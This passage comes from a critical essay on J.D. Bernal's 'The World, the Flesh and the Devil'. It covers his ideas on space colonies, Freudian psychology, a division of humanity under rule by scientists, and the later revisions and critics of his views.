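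He had fewer doubts about designing other organisms. Microbes in closed tanks would refine oil and make food, and later, once people understood the ecological risks, others would mine the sea and clean up waste in the open. Then biologists would breed trees to grow on comets. Dyson described comets as rich in water, carbon and nitrogen, and lacking only warmth and air. He estimated that the sun has billions of them, with a combined surface one thousand to ten thousand times the earth's. Five billion comets, each five miles across, would have about two thousand times the earth's area.

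A tree could supply both if biologists redesigned the skin of its leaves. The skin would have to block harsh ultraviolet light, hold in water, let visible light through and lose very little heat. Such leaves would work as far out as Saturn, and beyond that they could grow mirrors to concentrate the sunlight. On a body ten miles across, gravity is so weak that a trunk could rise for hundreds of miles without breaking under its own weight. The tree would send its oxygen down to the roots, where the settlers would live.

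Bernal had given his celestial globe a skin with a chlorophyll-like fluid under it, so Dyson was partly proposing to grow what Bernal had proposed to build. Dyson also expected self-reproducing machines to construct Bernal's floating cities nearer the sun. He summarised "The Flesh" as a proposal to replace failing organs until people became a symbiosis of brain and machine, but he did not adopt this idea of mechanised man. His settlers live among the tree trunks in ordinary human bodies.

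## The mind, the division of humanity and rule by scientists

Bernal thought that people would never build celestial globes or become mechanised men unless they wanted to. He considered the Devil the hardest of the three obstacles because "he is inside ourselves, we cannot see him". Psychology offered little help, and Bernal compared it with physics in the time of Aristotle, since psychologists had only a vocabulary and some general descriptions of motives. He asked only what in the mind might slow or stop the changes he had already described, and did not try to predict how minds would develop.

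### What could stop progress

People might lose the capacity for creative thought, or they might keep it and no longer care to use it for human progress. The first danger did not worry Bernal much. He compared specialists, who were losing touch with one another, to an army that has advanced too fast and must halt until its communications catch up. Scientists still worked like hunters, alone or in small parties, and he thought they would have to become farmers, with planned projects employing hundreds of people for many years. They might lose their originality as a result, but he hoped that better education would leave even routine workers able to change the course of the research.

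The historian Eric Hobsbawm, reviewing a biography of Bernal in the London Review of Books in 2006, thought the Second World War had proved Bernal right about large-scale planned research, since there was no other way to build a nuclear weapon. Bernal does not mention this success in the foreword.

Bernal worried more about desire. Sigmund Freud had taught that people take up science and art to make up for more primitive desires they cannot satisfy. Bernal saw that this could harm science, because if a better psychology let people satisfy those desires directly, they might settle forever into eating, drinking, love-making, dancing and singing. But ending their inner conflicts might also give them more energy than they lost, and let them live fully human and fully intellectual lives at once.

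Bernal favoured the second outcome, and his reasons came from Freud's division of the mind into the id, which holds the primitive wishes, the ego, which deals with reality, and the super-ego, which holds the ideals. Rationalists had wanted the super-ego to rule, but its standards left the id no outlet, and its ideals were partly distorted wishes. Other people had wanted to give the wishes free play, but the wishes were infantile and contradicted one another. Bernal thought psychologists could now bring the ideals into line with reality and make the id harmless. He thought this made the progress he had outlined "almost necessary", because healthy, intelligent people would need to transform the universe and themselves. He asserted this last step without arguing for it, and a well-balanced person might be just as happy with a modest pursuit such as gardening.

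Bernal thought that hatred of machines could defeat even a strong desire for progress. He admitted feeling some distaste himself when he imagined the bodily changes. Faster change would provoke more violent reactions, but it would also give more power to the people bringing it about, and so far they had always won. He thought they might lose if mechanical civilisation suffered a crisis, most likely one caused by society's failure to adjust to its machines. He saw signs of a reaction against machines in recent books by Aldous Huxley and D. H. Lawrence, but did not predict which side would win.

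### Two kinds of humanity

Bernal ends "The Devil" by suggesting that humanity might instead split, without either side having to win. Before pursuing this idea, he argues in "Synthesis" that space would suit mechanised man, who would need so little oxygen and food that he could do without the celestial globe. The difficulties would again be mental. Surgeons would probably alter bodies without considering the mental effects, which might wreck the whole organism or greatly increase its powers. Sexual instincts would have to turn partly into research but mostly into art. Mechanised men would also choose whichever mood suited their work. Bernal thinks this ability would be very dangerous for present-day people, most of whom would choose permanent ecstasy.

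In "Possibility", Bernal concedes that the whole picture seems unbelievable even where the parts seem plausible, but he gives even odds that humanity will be transformed into one or more new species. He gives no separate odds for a split in humanity.

Bernal bases his argument for a split in humanity on the purpose of society. Up to now, people have cooperated to get food and comfort. Once they have both, some may begin to live in order to think. Evolution rarely transforms a whole population; most fish, for example, stayed in the sea when others moved onto land. Earlier aristocracies never became separate species because they differed only superficially from everyone else, who could copy them, but scientists might keep diverging from the rest of humanity.

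Scientists would gain power by giving advice. Their advisory bodies would keep the world running as an efficient machine for food and comfort, while the scientists pursued their own research. Everyone else would enjoy their bodies, the arts and religion, in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". The scientists and those who thought like them might be a tenth of the population. Once they began altering their bodies, a real barrier would separate the two groups, and the majority would notice too late to do anything about it.

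Bertrand Russell was appalled by the idea of rulers with such powers. Bernal replied that only scientists could keep these powers for long, because clever people shut out of any other ruling class would eventually overthrow it. This reply concerns the stability of such rule, so Russell could have accepted it and still been appalled.

Bernal also gave reasons why no split would come soon. Laboratories were starting to resemble factories and needed more and more workers from outside science. They also needed more first-class minds, which had to come from the whole population until someone could recognise a future genius in an infant or an egg cell. Such wide recruitment makes it hard for scientists to become a hereditary caste. Scientists were also conventional people who resembled their neighbours in everything except their work, and they would be as shocked as anyone to hear that they were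 founding a new species.

Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken. Scientific institutions would control large funds and carry out experiments that outsiders could not judge. He doubted that a capitalist state would let them become that rich and powerful, so he thought "complete proletarian dictatorship" would probably have to come first. In a Soviet state that no longer feared capitalist attack, the scientific institutions "would in fact gradually become the government". Schools would teach people to value science above morals or politics, and scientists would feel more loyalty to science than to humanity.

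Bernal imagined a chilling future for the unaltered majority. The altered minority might have to reduce the majority's numbers "in self-defence". Space offered "a very convenient solution", because the altered could leave and the unaltered could keep the earth. The earth might then become a "human zoo", run so cleverly that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment. Bernal remarks that this should please both sides, and it is hard to tell how far he was joking. He then concedes that it somehow fails to satisfy, because people want the future to be mysterious and do not really want what is probable.

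### Freud in the foreword

In the foreword, Bernal writes that the section on the Devil "remains the most important" but that he had expressed it "too much in Freudian terms which are likely to be superseded".

He had once been a passionate Freudian. *The Psychoanalytic Passion of J.D. Bernal in 1920s Cambridge* (Forrester, 2010) quotes his diary for June 1921, when a travelling enthusiast named Jonty Hanaghan spoke to a group of students about love: "This at last is the new religion". A year or two later Bernal predicted that psychology would replace economics as the scientific basis of communism. But he had begun to move away from Freud by 1931, about two years after the essay's publication, when he wrote a manuscript dismissing self-development and self-expression as reactionary aims.

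By 1937 Bernal had broken completely with Freud. In *Psycho-Analysis and Marxism*, a review of R. Osborn's attempt to reconcile Freud with Marx, Bernal (1937) called Freud's theory "just one more form of subjective philosophy". Freud had studied the middle-class family and generalised to the whole human race, whereas Bernal now held that society moulds human nature and so must be understood first. He still credited Freud's clinical work and some of the patterns of behaviour it had revealed, but he thought Freud's influence was politically "profoundly dangerous" and tended towards fascism.

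Bernal's verdict in the foreword is surprisingly mild. He writes that Freud's terms are "likely to be superseded", although he had rejected the theory behind them thirty-one years earlier. He criticises only how he expressed the chapter, which suggests that he still accepted much of its substance. Much of the chapter does not depend on Freud, including the passages on specialisation and the hatred of machines. But his main reason for expecting contented people to keep wanting knowledge came from Freud, and he does not offer another in the foreword.

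### Memory and animal behaviour

Bernal mentions two other sciences in the foreword. The first is the study of memory, which "now appears to have a chemical basis". He cites no research, but several laboratories were working on the question. In the mid-1960s Bernard Agranoff and his colleagues at the University of Michigan trained goldfish to swim over a barrier when a light came on, to avoid an electric shock. They injected some of the fish with puromycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. Fish injected immediately after training had forgotten the lesson three days later, while fish injected an hour after training remembered it. Fish injected before training could still learn the task. The fish apparently needed new protein to form a lasting memory, but not to learn.

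Other researchers claimed, more boldly, that molecules could carry a memory from one animal to another. In 1965 a group in Los Angeles reported that they had injected untrained rats with RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, taken from the brains of trained rats, and that the untrained rats then behaved as if partly trained. The next year, twenty-three scientists announced that they could not reproduce such results.

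Bernal's more modest idea, a brief remark about the chemistry of memory, has held up well. Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories through chemical changes that alter the strength of connections between nerve cells. One puzzle is how memories outlast the proteins involved, which the body soon replaces. In 2024 Panayiotis Tsokas, Todd Sacktor and colleagues reported that two proteins, KIBRA and PKMzeta, bind to each other at strengthened connections in mice, and that drugs that kept them apart disrupted established memories. But the chemistry of memory explains how people retain what they learn, and "The Devil" is mostly about what they want, so it could not have replaced Freud's ideas in Bernal's argument.

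The second science is ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, which he hoped would "help to deduce the future of mankind from its origins". Its best-known writers were making large claims about human nature. Konrad Lorenz argued in *On Aggression*, published in English in 1966, that aggression is an instinct that builds up until it finds an outlet. He thought that wolves have strong inhibitions against killing one another, but that humans had invented weapons too quickly to evolve matching inhibitions. Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* (1967) traced human sex, family life and fighting to apes that had become hunters. Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, was more cautious. He argued in 1968 that researchers should use ethology's methods to study people instead of extending its findings about animals to them.

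Bernal had already compared human societies with those of insects in 1929, so it was natural for him to look to ethology. But in 1937 he had criticized Freud for starting from a fixed human nature and deriving society from it, and one could criticize Lorenz and Morris on much the same grounds. He may have softened his view or hoped for a better ethology than theirs.

Bernal makes the remark about ethology just after his harshest judgment on the book, that the synthetic chapters "need most alteration and real predictive power". He identifies no specific prediction in them as wrong, so he could have meant dimorphism, government by scientists, the human zoo or all of them. He adds that he cannot say where revision might lead, and a lecture he wrote with the crystallographer Alan Mackay in 1965 may help to explain why. In *Towards a Science of Science*, Bernal and Mackay (1966) describe psychology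 as "more difficult than molecular biology" and the science of whole societies as "hardly beginning". Bernal had said nearly the same of psychology in 1929.

### Whether he still expected scientists to rule

Some of Bernal's writing after 1929 fits badly with the idea of a docile majority under scientific management. In the 1937 review he argued that communist leadership comes from below and that a communist "is urged to think, not to trust". In remarks on research in poorer countries, which Jane Bernal quotes from a 1965 publication, he insisted that research should be done "with people and by people".

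Bernal's long history of science and society, *Science in History*, first appeared in 1954. Stephen Toulmin, reviewing its third edition in The New York Review of Books, quotes Bernal's conclusion that "science implies socialism", by which he meant that planned production would have to replace capitalism. Toulmin also quotes him, without naming the work, praising the Soviet system for leaving "the direction of science to scientists". In 1929 Bernal had given scientists a much larger role, expecting them to direct everything else as well.

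Bernal was still interested in what might replace humanity. Toulmin quotes another passage in which Bernal suggests that electronic brains may lead to a combination of organisms and electronics that "may ultimately make its organismal originator superfluous". This idea is similar to the end of "The Flesh", but in the words Toulmin quotes, Bernal does not mention a ruling caste of scientists or a division of humanity.

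By 1968 Bernal had also lost much of his confidence in the Soviet government. In his unfinished article on Czechoslovakia, he called the Soviet invasion "stupid and illegal". According to Jane Bernal, he blamed Soviet rulers whom the Cold War had made more suspicious and who were becoming more reactionary. He conceded that a people might decide peacefully, after years of communist rule, that they preferred the old ways. He still hoped that an independent Czech state would defend socialism and help it spread. Hobsbawm's statement in the London Review of Books that Bernal never criticised the Soviet Union is therefore wrong, although Bernal's article stayed unpublished.

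Bernal dated the foreword three months after the invasion. In 1929 he had expected scientists to come to power through a Soviet state that felt safe, but he now described its rulers as acting out of suspicion. He probably no longer expected scientists to take over the Soviet government in the foreseeable future, though none of his late statements settles the question. He was also much gloomier about the future in general. In a 1967 essay he wrote that "many now alive may see the beginning of the end of humanity", which is hard to reconcile with the even odds he had once given on its transformation.

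### Critics of his faith in science

In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal called for society to plan its research, and the biologist John Baker and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi attacked him for it. Baker joked that Bernal would soon be telling him which dye to use on his microscope slides. According to Hilary and Steven Rose's essay for Verso, Bernal replied that scientists needed freedom of thought at the bench and that planning would create the conditions for it.

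Western experience supports that reply. Toulmin observed in 1966 that governments on both sides of the Cold War now planned their research, and that even writers in a journal edited under Polanyi's oversight assumed that scientists should help to shape national policy. The same experience counts against Bernal's belief that capitalism would hold science back. Bernal and Mackay themselves reported that the United States would spend about 21 billion dollars on research and development in 1965, or 3.2 per cent of its national product. In 1929 Bernal had thought it unlikely that an ordinary capitalist state would let scientific institutions grow so wealthy.

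The Lysenko affair did more damage to his case. In 1948 Stalin personally backed Lysenko's rejection of genetics, and Hobsbawm writes that some three thousand biologists lost their jobs. The Soviet government was deciding which science was true, the reverse of what Bernal had expected in 1929, yet he defended it. The Roses found that he gave Lysenko less prominence in each new edition of *Science in History* but never publicly examined his own part in the affair.

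The Roses also criticise Bernal's optimism more generally. They argue that he worried about too little science, whereas people now often suffer from too much of the wrong kind, such as research that produces pollution and weapons. They add that scientists have split into elite managers and insecure research workers. If so, scientists are hardly the united class that he imagined leaving the rest of humanity behind.

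The Irish philosopher Helena Sheehan gives the best defence of Bernal in a 2006 paper on his philosophy and politics. She concedes that he should have been more critical of the Soviet Union and that he underestimated how far capitalism would absorb science. On Lysenko, she argues that there was a real debate about heredity and environment, and that Bernal gave his own side the benefit of the doubt in an embattled world. This makes his conduct easier to understand, but it doesn't answer the objection that the Soviet authorities had overruled the scientists. She is more persuasive about capitalism. Money for research is now plentiful, but she argues that commercial pressure increasingly determines what scientists study and can corrupt their work. Bernal may therefore have been right that capitalism would frustrate science, even if he was wrong about how.
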